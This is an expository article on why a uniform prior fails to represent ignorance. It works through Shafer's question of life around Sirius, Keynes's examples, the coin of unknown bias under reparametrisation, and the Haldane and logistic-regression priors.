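# Why a uniform prior does not express ignorance: Shafer's three hypotheses, the coin of unknown bias, and the attempts at repair

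## What a prior is, and what ignorance could mean

A *prior probability distribution*, or prior, assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses before particular data arrive. In Bayesian statistics, a person combines the prior with the data to get a second distribution, the *posterior*, and bases every conclusion on it. The method requires a prior, and someone who knows little often picks a *uniform prior*, which assigns the same probability to every hypothesis on a list, or equal probability to ranges of equal length for an unknown number.

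Two examples challenge the common view that a uniform prior means "I know nothing". In Glenn Shafer's question about life around the star Sirius, adding a third hypothesis to the list changes the probability of the first. For a coin of unknown bias, a prior that is uniform for the chance of heads is not uniform for the odds.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Two players, A and B, are about to play a series of games. One is stronger, but nobody knows which. *Mémoire sur les probabilités*, by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, printed in 1781, gave the stronger player a chance of (1 + α)/2 of winning any one game and the weaker player (1 − α)/2. If α = 1/2, these chances are 3/4 and 1/4. Before any play there is no reason to favour either player, so the hypotheses "A is stronger" and "B is stronger" each get a prior of 1/2, and then B wins the first game.

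The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a win for B | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is stronger | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| B is stronger | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

In symbols, with H for a hypothesis and D for the data, this is *Bayes' rule*:

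P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability that H and D are both true can be written as P(H) × P(D | H) or as P(D) × P(H | D). Setting these equal and dividing by P(D) gives the rule. The English clergyman Thomas Bayes proved the steps in this derivation in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*. His friend Richard Price sent the essay to the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes's death.

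Laplace's rule for inferring causes has no visible prior. To find the probability of a cause, he divided the probability that it would produce the event by the sum of the same probabilities for all the causes. He had earlier assigned each of the n causes a probability of 1/n, which cancels. Under a uniform prior, the posterior is therefore the likelihoods rescaled to sum to 1. Part of the uniform prior's attraction is that it drops out of the formula, which makes it easy to forget that anyone chose it.

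### Partitions and additivity

The two hypotheses in the table form a *partition* (Shafer's "frame of discernment"), a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. The list must be exhaustive and exclusive, which Mana (2016) illustrates with a die in *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics*. Every throw shows one of the six faces, and no throw shows two. "Even" and "odd" also form a partition of the throws. Merging 2, 4 and 6 into "even" is a *coarsening*, and splitting "even" back into the three faces is a *refinement*.

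*Additivity* connects the two levels. If A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Bayes argued for this from prices. Suppose three events exclude one another, and promises to pay N pounds if each happens are worth a, b and c pounds respectively. Together, the promises pay N pounds if any of the events happens, and they are worth a + b + c pounds. Since Bayes defined probability as the value of the promise divided by the sum promised, the probabilities add.

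Additivity determines the probability of an event from the probabilities of its outcomes, but not the reverse. If each face of the die has probability 1/6, "even" must have probability 1/2. But if we have only assigned 1/2 to "even", nothing yet determines how to divide it among 2, 4 and 6.

Jean d'Alembert once made the mistake of spreading probability evenly over the wrong list of cases. To find the probability of at least one head in two tosses of a symmetric coin, he counted three cases: heads on the first toss, which makes the second unnecessary; tails then heads; and tails twice. Two of the three are favourable, so he got 2/3. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), counted the four possible sequences instead and got 3/4. D'Alembert's first case combines two of those sequences, so its probability is 1/2, while his other cases have probability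 1/4 each. A prior that is uniform over the four sequences cannot also be uniform over the three cases. Here we know to use the four sequences because we know how the coin behaves.

### Densities and the change-of-variable rule

An unknown length can take any value in a range, so a list of probabilities cannot describe it. We use a *density* instead, which is a curve p(x) such that the area under it between two points is the probability that x lies between them. The height of the curve is probability per unit of x, so it depends on the unit and can exceed 1. A length that is uniform between 0 and 1 metre has a density of 1 per metre, or 0.01 per centimetre.

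A *reparametrisation* describes the same unknown with another number, y = g(x), where g always rises or always falls. The density of y follows in three steps.

1. A narrow interval of x-values, of width |dx|, has probability p(x) × |dx|.
2. Whenever x lies in that interval, y lies in a matching interval of width |dy|, and the other way round. The two descriptions pick out one event, which has one probability, so (density of y) × |dy| = p(x) × |dx|.
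3. Dividing by |dy| gives: density of y = p(x) × |dx/dy|.

The new density is the old density times the absolute derivative of the old variable with respect to the new one.

If the side s of a square is uniform between 0 and 1 metre, its area a = s² has density ds/da = 1/(2√a), because s = √a. This density is very high near zero and falls to 1/2 at a = 1. Sides between 0.10 and 0.11 have probability 0.01, and the matching areas run from 0.0100 to 0.0121, an interval 0.0021 wide. Sides between 0.90 and 0.91 also have probability 0.01, but their areas cover an interval 0.0181 wide, so the same probability is spread more thinly. A uniform density stays uniform under a reparametrisation only if the stretching is the same everywhere, as it is between metres and centimetres.

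### The Beta family

For a coin's unknown chance of heads, θ, statisticians often write their beliefs as a *Beta distribution*. Beta(a, b) is the density on the interval from 0 to 1 proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1)

with a and b positive. Its mean is a/(a + b), and for a given mean it becomes narrower as a + b grows. When a = b = 1 both exponents are zero and the curve is flat, so Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior.

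A Beta prior is convenient because it is easy to update. If θ is the chance of heads, a particular sequence with h heads and t tails has likelihood θ^h × (1−θ)^t. Multiplying this by a Beta(a, b) prior adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + t). After 7 heads and 3 tails, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(8, 4), with mean 0.67. Someone who began with Beta(50, 50), a fairly firm belief that the coin is close to fair, moves to Beta(57, 53), with mean 0.52. Each mean is also the probability of heads on the next toss.

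### How Bayes and Laplace came to uniform priors

The *principle of indifference* is the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when the evidence does not distinguish between them. The economist John Maynard Keynes named it and criticised it at length in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). A short history, *The Principle of Indifference*, finds the idea as early as Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars conjectandi* (1713), in a remark about drawing balls from an urn, and credits Johannes von Kries with naming it the "principle of insufficient reason" in 1886. Laplace built the idea into his definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases, where "equally possible" means that we are equally undecided about them. He imagined three urns, A, B and C, one full of black balls and two full of white. If we don't know which is which, the probability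 of drawing black from C is 1/3. It rises to 1/2 if we learn that A holds white balls, and to 1 if we learn that B does too.

Bayes had a harder problem, because his unknown was itself a chance. He asked how probable it is that an event's chance lies between two stated values, given how often the event has happened and failed. He imagined a table so level that a ball is equally likely to come to rest on any two parts of equal size. Where the first ball stops fixes a line across the table. A second ball is then thrown repeatedly, and each throw that stops on a given side of the line counts as a success. The position of the line gives the chance of success, θ, which is uniform between 0 and 1 because the table is level. After p successes and q failures, the posterior density of θ is proportional to θ^p × (1−θ)^q, which in modern notation is Beta(p + 1, q + 1).

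Everything so far is a theorem about a table. Bayes then wanted to apply it to an event about which we know nothing. According to Price's letter, he had first meant to assume that equal ranges of the chance are equally probable, but he came to suspect that some readers would not find this reasonable, and he moved his reasons into a separate note. His argument in the note is subtler than the one people usually attribute to him. If I know nothing about an event, Bayes reasoned, I have no ground for expecting any one number of successes in n trials rather than another. On the table, too, each number from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). So I may treat the unknown event as if the table had produced it.

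Bayes's indifference therefore concerns the counts that someone could observe, and the uniform prior for θ follows if this indifference holds for every number of trials n. The probability of n successes in n trials is the average of θ^n, and only the uniform density gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a single trial, any prior symmetric about 1/2 satisfies the condition. The encyclopedia entry *Bayes, Thomas* describes the step from the table to the unknown event as an argument by analogy, which does not follow from any standard axiom.

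Laplace reached similar methods, apparently without knowing the essay. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls the 1774 memoir the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, the inference from observed events back to their causes. By 1781 Laplace's rule was to treat all values from zero to one as equally probable when nothing was given in advance about the possibility of an event. He applied it to the births of boys and girls.

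Laplace did not always equate ignorance with a flat curve, though. For the errors of an astronomical observer, he assumed a largest possible error a, equal probability for errors of the same size in either direction, and less probability for larger errors. He averaged over all the curves that satisfy those conditions and got a density of (1/2a) × log(a/x) for an error of size x in a given direction, which peaks sharply at zero.

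### Known symmetry and missing evidence

Under the principle of indifference, someone who knows only that a die has six faces, and not whether it is loaded, gives each face a probability of 1/6. Someone who has weighed and measured the die and found it symmetric gives the same probabilities, but on much more evidence.

Laplace saw that known symmetry and ignorance give different probabilities when there is more than one trial. The probability of heads from a symmetric coin and the probability that A beats B, when nobody knows their skills, are both 1/2. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4. But if the stronger player wins each game with probability (1 + α)/2, the probability that A wins the first two games is (1 + α²)/4, which is 5/16 when α = 1/2, because A may well be the stronger. If B has already won a game, the probability that A wins the next two drops to 3/16, whereas the probability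 of two more heads is 1/4 whatever the earlier tosses were. Laplace also noted that past throws of a die known to be symmetric don't affect the probability of the next. Someone who knows nothing about the die should learn from a throw. If their prior is uniform over all possible sets of six chances, throwing a six raises the probability of another from 1/6 to 2/7.

Keynes described the difference as one of *weight*, the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability rather than how far that evidence favors one side. The probability of drawing a white ball from an urn of black and white balls is 1/2 whether we know the colors are equally common or have no idea of the proportions, but it has less weight in the second case. New relevant evidence always adds weight, even when it leaves the probability unchanged. Keynes was unsure how much the notion mattered in practice. Machine-learning researchers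 make a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta et al., 2023) uses the example of a coin, whose outcomes remain variable however many times it is tossed, though enough tosses will show whether it is biased.

A distribution over the chance θ can separate the two states, at least for the coin. Knowledge that the coin is fair puts all the probability on θ = 1/2, so ten heads in a row leave the probability of heads on the next toss at 1/2. Under Beta(1, 1), the same ten heads raise it to 11/12. But the problem then recurs for the distribution over θ. The carpenter who levelled Bayes's table has good evidence that θ is uniformly distributed and uses Beta(1, 1), but someone facing Bayes's wholly unknown event uses the same prior with no evidence about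 θ.

### What people have asked of an ignorance prior

One demand is equal treatment. If the evidence does not distinguish the hypotheses, swapping their names should not change the prior. For Laplace's three urns, only the prior 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 meets this demand, and on any finite partition only the uniform prior does.

People have also wanted a prior that does not depend on how someone describes the problem. Two people with the same evidence should assign the same probability to every proposition that both can state. If one person's partition refines the other's, the finer probabilities should add up to the coarser ones. If one thinks about the side of a square and the other about its area, the change-of-variable rule should turn one density into the other.

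Another aim is for the data to dominate, so that the posterior depends as little as possible on the choice of prior. For example, after a very large number of births, p boys and q girls, Laplace's formula gives nearly the same probabilities for the next few births as setting the chance of a boy at p/(p + q).

Keynes quotes George Boole, the nineteenth-century logician, as holding that the proper expression for entire ignorance of an event is the indefinite form 0/0 rather than the fraction 1/2. On that view, a statement of ignorance would contain no definite probability.

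## First check: regroup the hypotheses

Unlike Boole's 0/0, a uniform prior commits a person to definite probabilities, which depend on the list of hypotheses. A simple check is to write a second list that someone with exactly the same evidence could have used, put a uniform prior on it too, and compare the probabilities of any proposition that both lists can express.

### Life around Sirius

The standard example, from the statistician Glenn Shafer's 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, is the question of whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. Someone with no evidence either way might list two hypotheses, "life" and "no life", and give each a probability of 1/2. Someone else with no evidence might consider that Sirius may not have planets, and list three hypotheses: "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets". A uniform prior on this list gives life a probability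 of 1/3.

By additivity, the second person gives "no life" a probability of 2/3, and "planets" 2/3 as well, because Shafer's list assumes that life needs a planet. So this person thinks planets are twice as likely as no planets, without having looked at the star. Nobody can consistently apply the principle of indifference to every coarsening and refinement of a list at once. Kass and Wasserman (1996) call this the *partitioning paradox* in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*.

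The second person's longer list contains no extra fact about Sirius, since the first person also knows that a star can lack planets. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, asks why the probability of one hypothesis should depend on how finely someone has described the other.

If someone divides "no life" into m hypotheses (no planets, only gas giants, rocky planets that are all too hot, and so on), a uniform prior gives life a probability of 1/(m + 1). That is 1/10 for m = 9 and 1/100 for m = 99, and it tends to zero as m grows. Splitting "life" instead raises its probability. Dubois's *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures* gives a variant in which the hypotheses about life beyond Earth are animal life, plant life only, and no life, so life gets 2/3. With k kinds of life and m kinds of lifelessness, life gets k/(k + m), which can be any fraction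 between 0 and 1. So we cannot work out someone's probability for life from their use of a uniform prior unless we also know their list of hypotheses.

### Lack of belief and disbelief

Shafer complained that the Bayesian theory "cannot distinguish between lack of belief and disbelief". A person lacks belief in life around Sirius if they have no evidence for it, and disbelieves in it if they have evidence against it. Someone who has never studied the matter lacks belief in both "life" and "no life", and might want to give both a low number. But the two probabilities must sum to 1, so a low number for "life" forces a high number for "no life".

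An astronomer who has searched for signs of life and found the results mildly discouraging could also assign 2/3 to "no life", so the second person's number doesn't show whether it came from evidence or ignorance. *"Additivity" versus "Maxitivity" at the heart of the paradoxical and efficient nature of Statistics* (2010) attributes the problem to adding probabilities: if we have no information about three hypotheses, we can't have better knowledge of "the first or the second" than of the third, yet adding the first two probabilities gives a number that looks like support. Shafer's alternative was a belief function, which in its vacuous form gives "life" and "no life" zero support each.

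### Evidence does not remove the difference

Suppose an instrument now picks up a signal that is four times as probable if there is life as it is under either "planets but no life" or "no planets". Since the two ways of being lifeless give the signal the same probability, "no life" as a whole gives it that probability too, and the two people agree completely about the likelihoods. Bayes' rule gives:

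| List | Prior for life | Prior for no life | Posterior odds of life | Posterior for life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hypotheses | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 to 1 | 4/5 |
| Three hypotheses | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 to 1 | 2/3 |

The signal multiplies both people's odds by four, so the second person's odds remain half the first person's. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise the odds to 16 to 1 and 8 to 1, or probabilities of 0.94 and 0.89. The probabilities converge as evidence accumulates, but the odds always differ by a factor of two, and after one signal that difference could easily change a decision. Someone who would pay for a better telescope only if life were at least 3/4 probable would pay on the first list and refuse on the second. If the list included ninety-nine ways of being lifeless, the same signal would raise the probability of life only to 4/103, or about 0.04.

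The same thing happens when the unknown is a proportion. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, considers objects drawn from a very large population in which an unknown fraction θ is black. If one observer records only "black" or "not black", a uniform prior for θ is Beta(1, 1). If a second observer records "black", "white" or "coloured" and puts a uniform prior on all possible sets of three proportions, the density for θ is 2(1 − θ), which is Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. After ten black objects in a row, the probability that the next is black is 11/12 for the first observer and 11/13 for the second. Both have recorded the same data, so the difference comes only from how they classify objects that aren't black.

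### Keynes's countries

Keynes pointed out this problem half a century before Shafer. In *A Treatise on Probability* he supposed that we know nothing about the area or population of the world's countries. A man is then as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. By the same principle, he is as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the first two judgements imply that he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. If we know that he lives in one of the three places, France gets a probability of 1/3 when Great Britain and Ireland are listed separately and 1/2 when they are combined.

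Keynes thought that knowing the British Isles consist of two parts gives us no reason to favour them. The number of subdivisions we can name in a place is no evidence about how many people live there. Likewise, in Shafer's example, the number of ways we can name for a star to be lifeless is no evidence that it is lifeless.

Another of Keynes's examples is a book that nobody has described to us. If we compare "this book is red" with its negation, we give each a probability of 1/2. We can do the same for "this book is black" and "this book is blue". These three propositions exclude one another, yet their probabilities add up to 3/2. A defender might object that we should have used our knowledge that a thing can't be two colours at once. Keynes answered that this is knowledge about colours, not about the book. If it is enough to stop us using the principle, the principle covers only cases in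 which we know nothing about either the thing or the property, and those are of no practical use. Counting the alternatives first would not help, because any proposition has infinitely many others that exclude it.

The economist William Stanley Jevons tried to find a proposition so obscure that 1/2 was the only reasonable probability to give it. He chose "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive". Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have given 1/2 to "a Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube". He suspected that our knowledge of the word "positive" had influenced Jevons's choice of example. Even with a meaningless subject, 1/2 seems natural only because we carry over a two-way division, positive or not, from numbers we understand.

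### Why equal belief breaks additivity

Call a proposition *uncertain* if the evidence neither establishes it nor rules it out. A person with no evidence might want to give every uncertain proposition the same value, v. With two hypotheses this works. The only uncertain propositions are the hypotheses themselves, and v = 1/2. With three or more it is impossible:

1. Let H₁, H₂ and H₃ be three of the hypotheses. "H₁ or H₂" is uncertain, because H₃ may be the true one. So H₁, H₂ and "H₁ or H₂" all have the value v.
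2. H₁ and H₂ exclude each other, so additivity requires v = v + v. Hence v = 0.
3. The negation of "H₁ or H₂" is uncertain as well, so it also has the value v. A proposition and its negation must sum to 1, so v + v = 1. Hence v = 1/2, which contradicts step 2.

As Dubois points out, a list of three hypotheses yields six uncertain propositions, and no prior can give all six the same probability. For Sirius, the six are the three hypotheses and their negations. The uniform prior gives 1/3 to each hypothesis and 2/3 to each negation, one of which is the odd-sounding "either there is life or there are no planets". A list of ten hypotheses yields 1,022 uncertain propositions, and although a uniform prior gives the ten hypotheses equal probability, it gives the full set of propositions nine different probabilities, from 1/10 to 9/10.

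The principle of indifference requires equal belief only among the members of a list, but *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) shows that applying it to every list gives all uncertain propositions the same degree of belief. Suppose A₁, A₂ and A₃ have equal belief. If we merge the last two and still have no reason to prefer either member of the new list, A₁ and "A₂ or A₃" also get equal belief. A₁ is on both lists, so its value can't have changed, and "A₂ or A₃" must have the value that A₂ and A₃ had separately. Repeating the argument with other mergers extends the result to every uncertain proposition.

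Norton's argument does not use additivity. The contradiction arises only if we also require degrees of belief to be probabilities, and Norton's own theory of ignorance drops that requirement. Anyone who keeps it must exempt some lists from indifference and say which ones.

### Indifference among indivisible cases

Keynes wanted to keep a restricted form of the principle. As Norton describes it, he proposed to block its use on lists that are coarsenings or refinements of one another, so that indifference applies only to alternatives we can't divide further. "The British Isles" fails this test because it divides into Great Britain and Ireland. D'Alembert's "heads on the first toss" also fails it.

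The rule gives the right answer for two tosses of a coin but no answer for Sirius. "Planets but no life" can be divided by the number of planets, and each of those cases can be divided again by the planets' sizes and distances, with no obvious place to stop. Great Britain and France can be divided into counties and departments, and then into towns. If we stop at the smallest divisions we can name, we are back to counting names, which Keynes had rejected as evidence. If we don't stop, we cannot use the principle at all under the rule. That may well be the correct conclusion, but it doesn't provide a prior for someone who needs one.

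Even when a finest list exists, a uniform prior on it can express a very strong opinion. Keynes discussed an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. We could treat every proportion as equally probable, or every *constitution*, where a constitution specifies the colour of each ball. The constitutions are the finer list. An urn of four balls has sixteen possible constitutions but only five possible proportions.

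Suppose we draw three balls without putting them back, and all three are white. If the five possible numbers of white balls were equally probable at the start, the last ball is white with probability 4/5. If the sixteen constitutions were equally probable, the probability is 1/2, because only two constitutions begin with three white balls, one for each colour of the last ball, and they remain equally probable. Under this second prior, the probability would still be 1/2 after 999 white draws from an urn of a thousand balls. A uniform prior on the indivisible cases therefore makes it impossible to learn about the remaining balls from those already drawn. This prior would suit someone who already knew something substantial about the urn, namely that each ball's colour had been settled by a separate toss of a fair coin.

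### Choosing the level of detail by judgement

Kass and Wasserman think that the paradox is not very serious in practice. A scientist uses judgement to pick a level of refinement that is meaningful for the problem, and it seldom matters that the list could be refined further. They mention two other defences. According to the historian Stephen Stigler, Laplace assumed that whoever posed the problem had already specified it so that the outcomes were equally likely. And when someone has a decision to make, its structure may determine which list is relevant.

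Judgement of this sort works for a die. In an example that Kass and Wasserman take from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, an observer can see the top of a die and one or two of its side faces. The observer could record the top number and also whether the visible spots on the sides add up to less than that number, the same, or more. This gives fourteen possible outcomes. If each gets 1/14, the faces can't all get 1/6, because fourteen is not divisible by six. (The method of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out prior that fits the known constraints, has the same problem, because without constraints it selects the uniform prior.) Nobody would use the list of fourteen to predict the top face. We prefer the list of six because we know how dice are made and how they fall. Norton argues more generally that physical symmetry of this kind is a more reliable guide to probabilities than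 an absence of reasons to favour one outcome.

We have no such knowledge about Sirius, so it is hard to see what the judgement could be about other than the probability of life. Norton finds it far-fetched that some property of one description would entitle us to be indifferent over that description alone. He adds that if there were such a property, the paradox would return for anyone who didn't know about it.

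Choosing the list to suit the decision also causes a problem. Suppose a person uses the list of two for a decision that depends only on whether there is life around Sirius, and the list of three for a decision that depends on both planets and life. A promise to pay £1 if there is life is then worth 50p to them in the first case and about 33p in the second. Someone else could sell them the promise for 50p and buy it back for about 33p, making a profit of about 17p whether or not there is life.

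The evidence can also require a longer list. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, a retrospective on his book, Shafer (2016) says that we must choose a level of detail, and that the list must be detailed enough to show what the evidence supports. If the clues suggest an inside job, Sherlock Holmes needs a list that separates insiders from outsiders. This is good advice under any theory of evidence, but it works badly with a uniform prior. Suppose a survey is about to look for planets around Sirius. With the list of two, the astronomer can't use the result until someone says how probable planets are if there is no life. The astronomer therefore moves to the list of three, and the probability of life falls from 1/2 to 1/3 before the survey has begun. The survey then finds planets, which rules out "no planets" and raises the probability of life to 1/2. The astronomer has learned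 that Sirius meets a necessary condition for life, but is no more confident of life than at the start.

Hutter favours a prior that replaces judgement with a formula. It gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. He proves that any simple regrouping changes these weights by at most a constant factor. Under his conventions, two weights can count as equal even if one is 2¹⁰⁰ times the other. This may do little harm when predicting a long sequence of data, because the data eventually overwhelm the constant. But the disagreement over Sirius is between 1/2 and 1/3, and a result that allows much larger factors can't settle it.

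### Keeping 1/2 for life

The last option is to fix the probability of life at 1/2 and divide the other half between "planets but no life" and "no planets". This is perfectly coherent. The finer probabilities add up to the coarser ones, and a signal that favours life by four to one leads to 4/5 on either list. The trouble is that someone could begin just as coherently with "planets" and "no planets" at 1/2 each, and then divide "planets" between life and no life. Together with the uniform prior on the list of three, that makes three candidates:

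| Prior | Life | Planets but no life | No planets | Life after the signal | Life after finding planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on three hypotheses | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Divide by life first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Divide by planets first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 1/2 |

The two posterior columns start from the prior separately: the first uses only the signal, and the second only the discovery of planets.

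A Bayesian might defend any of these as an honest description of someone's opinion. *Testing the Multiverse* (2017) argues similarly that ignorance is itself a state of knowledge, and that the purpose of probabilities is to describe such states. It also concedes that, for some pairs of unrelated propositions, it seems absurd to think a single number captures how far one supports the other. People with the same lack of evidence about Sirius could adopt any of the three rows in the table, so that lack of evidence can't determine which one they choose.

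Choosing a row requires an opinion about the subject. Anyone who keeps 1/2 for life also accepts a probability of 3/4 that Sirius has planets, and of 2/3 that there is life if it has planets. An astronomer might defend those figures by pointing to what is known about other stars. Someone who finds them surprising chose 1/2 without noticing what it implied, and has a reason to change it.

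## Second check: re-express the parameter

In the Sirius example, the two people disagreed because one had split a hypothesis that the other had left whole. When the unknown is a number, uniform priors can cause the same kind of disagreement even if nobody splits a hypothesis, because different numbers can describe the same possibility. One can check such a prior by putting a uniform prior on another number that describes the same unknown, then comparing the probabilities the two priors give to something observable.

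### The chance of heads and the chance of two heads

A standard example is a bent coin whose chance of heads, θ, is unknown. Let u = θ² be the chance that two tosses both come up heads. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one value of u, so "θ is 0.3" and "u is 0.09" describe the same coin. Someone who knows nothing about θ also knows nothing about u, and has as much reason to put a uniform prior on one as on the other.

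Under a uniform prior for θ, the probability of heads is the average of θ, and the probability of two heads is the average of θ²:

P(heads) = ∫₀¹ θ dθ = 1/2

P(two heads) = ∫₀¹ θ² dθ = 1/3

Two heads have a probability above 1/4 because a head on the first toss is evidence that the coin favours heads.

Under a uniform prior for u, the probability of two heads is the average of u. Since θ = √u, the probability of heads on one toss is the average of √u:

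P(two heads) = ∫₀¹ u du = 1/2

P(heads) = ∫₀¹ √u du = 2/3

The coin favours heads if θ is above 1/2, which is the same as u being above 1/4, and a uniform u is above 1/4 with probability 3/4. So a person who claimed to know nothing is now giving odds of 3 to 1 that an untossed coin favours heads. This opinion comes from the change of variable. If u has density 1, then θ has density |du/dθ| = 2θ, which is Beta(2, 1) and rises from 0 at θ = 0 to 2 at θ = 1.

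A third person might instead put a uniform prior on the probability of two tails, (1 − θ)², and reach the opposite opinion about the coin.

| Event | Uniform for θ | Uniform for the chance of two heads | Uniform for the chance of two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Two heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| One head and one tail | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two tails | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
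| The coin favours heads | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

We can make the opinion as strong as we like by considering longer runs. If we put a uniform prior on the chance of n heads in a row, θ has the distribution Beta(n, 1), so heads has probability n/(n + 1), and the coin favours heads with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. For a run of ten, these probabilities are 10/11 and 1023/1024.

Keynes's restriction to indivisible cases doesn't help here. It rules out indifference over a list of cases when another list divides them further, but θ and u are equally fine-grained, so neither divides the other's values.

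Everyone in the table is coherent. The person uniform about θ can work out the matching density for u, 1/(2√u), and will then give the same answers in either description. The fault is in the rule "if you know nothing about a number, be uniform about it", because the prior it gives depends on which number you apply it to. Bernardo and Ramón, in *An Introduction to Bayesian Reference Analysis*, put consistency under such changes first in their list of properties that any automatic method should have. The uniform rule fails this test. If the coin is tossed once and lands heads, the posterior for θ is Beta(2, 1) for the person who was uniform about θ and Beta(3, 1) for the person who was uniform about u.

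José Bernardo, a statistician who devised one of the best-known methods for choosing priors, discussed uniform priors in *Non-informative priors do not exist*, a dialogue with Irony and Singpurwalla (1997). Uniform priors were traditionally defended, he said, on the grounds that any other prior would reflect specific knowledge. He answered that "any prior reflects some form of knowledge", including a uniform one. According to him, statisticians widely recognised by the early 1920s that using uniform priors for everything made no sense.

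Bernardo made an exception for a *location parameter*, a number that shifts the distribution of the data without changing its shape, such as the true length when a ruler's errors follow the same pattern at every length. For other parameters, he warned, flat priors can be very informative. In his example, a flat prior on a set of unknown means implies strong knowledge about the sum of their squares. Similarly, if a hundred unknown numbers are each independently uniform between −1 and 1, the prior gives very little information about any one of them. But the average of their squares, which could be anything from 0 to 1, has a probability of about 97% of lying between 0.27 and 0.40.

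### Odds, log-odds and the Haldane prior

Gamblers describe a coin by its odds, θ/(1 − θ). If θ is uniform, the distribution of the odds is far from uniform. The odds lie between 0 and 1 with probability 1/2, between 1 and 2 with probability 1/6, and between 2 and 3 with probability 1/12.

Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, log(θ/(1 − θ)), because it treats the two sides of the coin alike, so that swapping heads with tails only changes its sign. It is 0 for a fair coin, 2.2 for θ = 0.9 and −2.2 for θ = 0.1, and it can take any value from minus infinity to infinity. When θ is uniform, the log-odds has a 46% probability of lying between −1 and 1, but only a 1.6% probability of lying between 4 and 6, an interval of the same width.

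Suppose that we are uniform about the log-odds instead. Its derivative with respect to θ is 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ), which equals 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the density of θ is proportional to

1 / (θ(1 − θ))

The prior that is uniform on the log-odds scale is called the *Haldane prior*. It has the form of a Beta density with a = b = 0, which the Beta family excludes. The log-odds scale is infinitely long, so a constant height gives an infinite total area, and no rescaling can make it 1. Statisticians call such a prior *improper* because it is not a probability distribution, although applying Bayes' rule to it can sometimes produce one.

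We can see what the Haldane prior expresses by making the log-odds uniform between −L and L and letting L grow. Values of θ between 0.01 and 0.99 correspond to log-odds between −4.6 and 4.6, so their probability is 4.6/L. This is 46% when L = 10 and 4.6% when L = 100. Someone whose prior is uniform over a wider range of log-odds is therefore more certain that the coin nearly always lands the same way.

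Zhu and Lu (2004), in *The Counter-intuitive Non-informative Prior for the Bernoulli Family*, reach the same result by another method. They take the priors Beta(c, c), all of which have a mean of 1/2, and let c shrink towards zero. The variance, 1/(4(2c + 1)), then approaches 1/4. The only distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with that variance puts half its probability on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1. With c = 0.01, after a single toss that lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 1.01/1.02, or about 99%. That would be reasonable for a coin from a bag in which almost every coin has two heads or two tails, but it is a strange result for a prior meant to express ignorance.

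Zhu and Lu describe the two-point distribution and the Haldane density as two interpretations of Beta(0, 0), but the two behave differently once there are data. The two-point distribution gives zero probability to any sequence that contains both a head and a tail, so it has no posterior after such a sequence. The Haldane density becomes Beta(h, t) after h heads and t tails. This is a proper distribution only if both sides have come up, so it would still be improper after a thousand heads in a row.

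Log-odds also matter because many practical models use them. In logistic regression, a statistician models the chance of an event, such as a patient's recovery, by writing its log-odds as a sum of measured quantities (age, dose and so on), each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. *Logistic regression models* (2025) points out that the priors chosen for the coefficients induce a prior on the chance itself.

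In the simplest case, the model has a single coefficient equal to the log-odds. An analyst who wants to be vague might give it a normal (bell-shaped) prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. That prior puts about 65% of its probability on chances below 1% or above 99%. A uniform prior on the chance, by comparison, gives the log-odds a standard deviation of only 1.8. Kamary and Robert (2014) quote a warning by Seaman and colleagues that a diffuse prior can stop being diffuse when someone transforms the parameter, and may then affect the conclusions in unintended ways. *Reference Analysis* goes further and calls the naive use of flat priors a frequent practice that can hide assumptions strong enough to dominate or even invalidate an analysis.

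### Counting heads or listing sequences

A person could also avoid parameters and be indifferent about what the coin will do. Bayes did this when he treated every number of successes in n trials as equally probable. If this holds for every n, the prior for θ must be uniform. But someone equally ignorant could treat every *sequence* of heads and tails as equally probable. Ten tosses have 11 possible numbers of heads but 1,024 possible sequences. Only one sequence has ten heads, while 252 have five.

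| Event in ten tosses | Each number of heads equally probable | Each sequence equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads | 1/11 | 1/1,024 |
| Five heads | 1/11 | 252/1,024, about 1/4 |
| Heads on the tenth toss, after nine heads | 10/11 | 1/2 |

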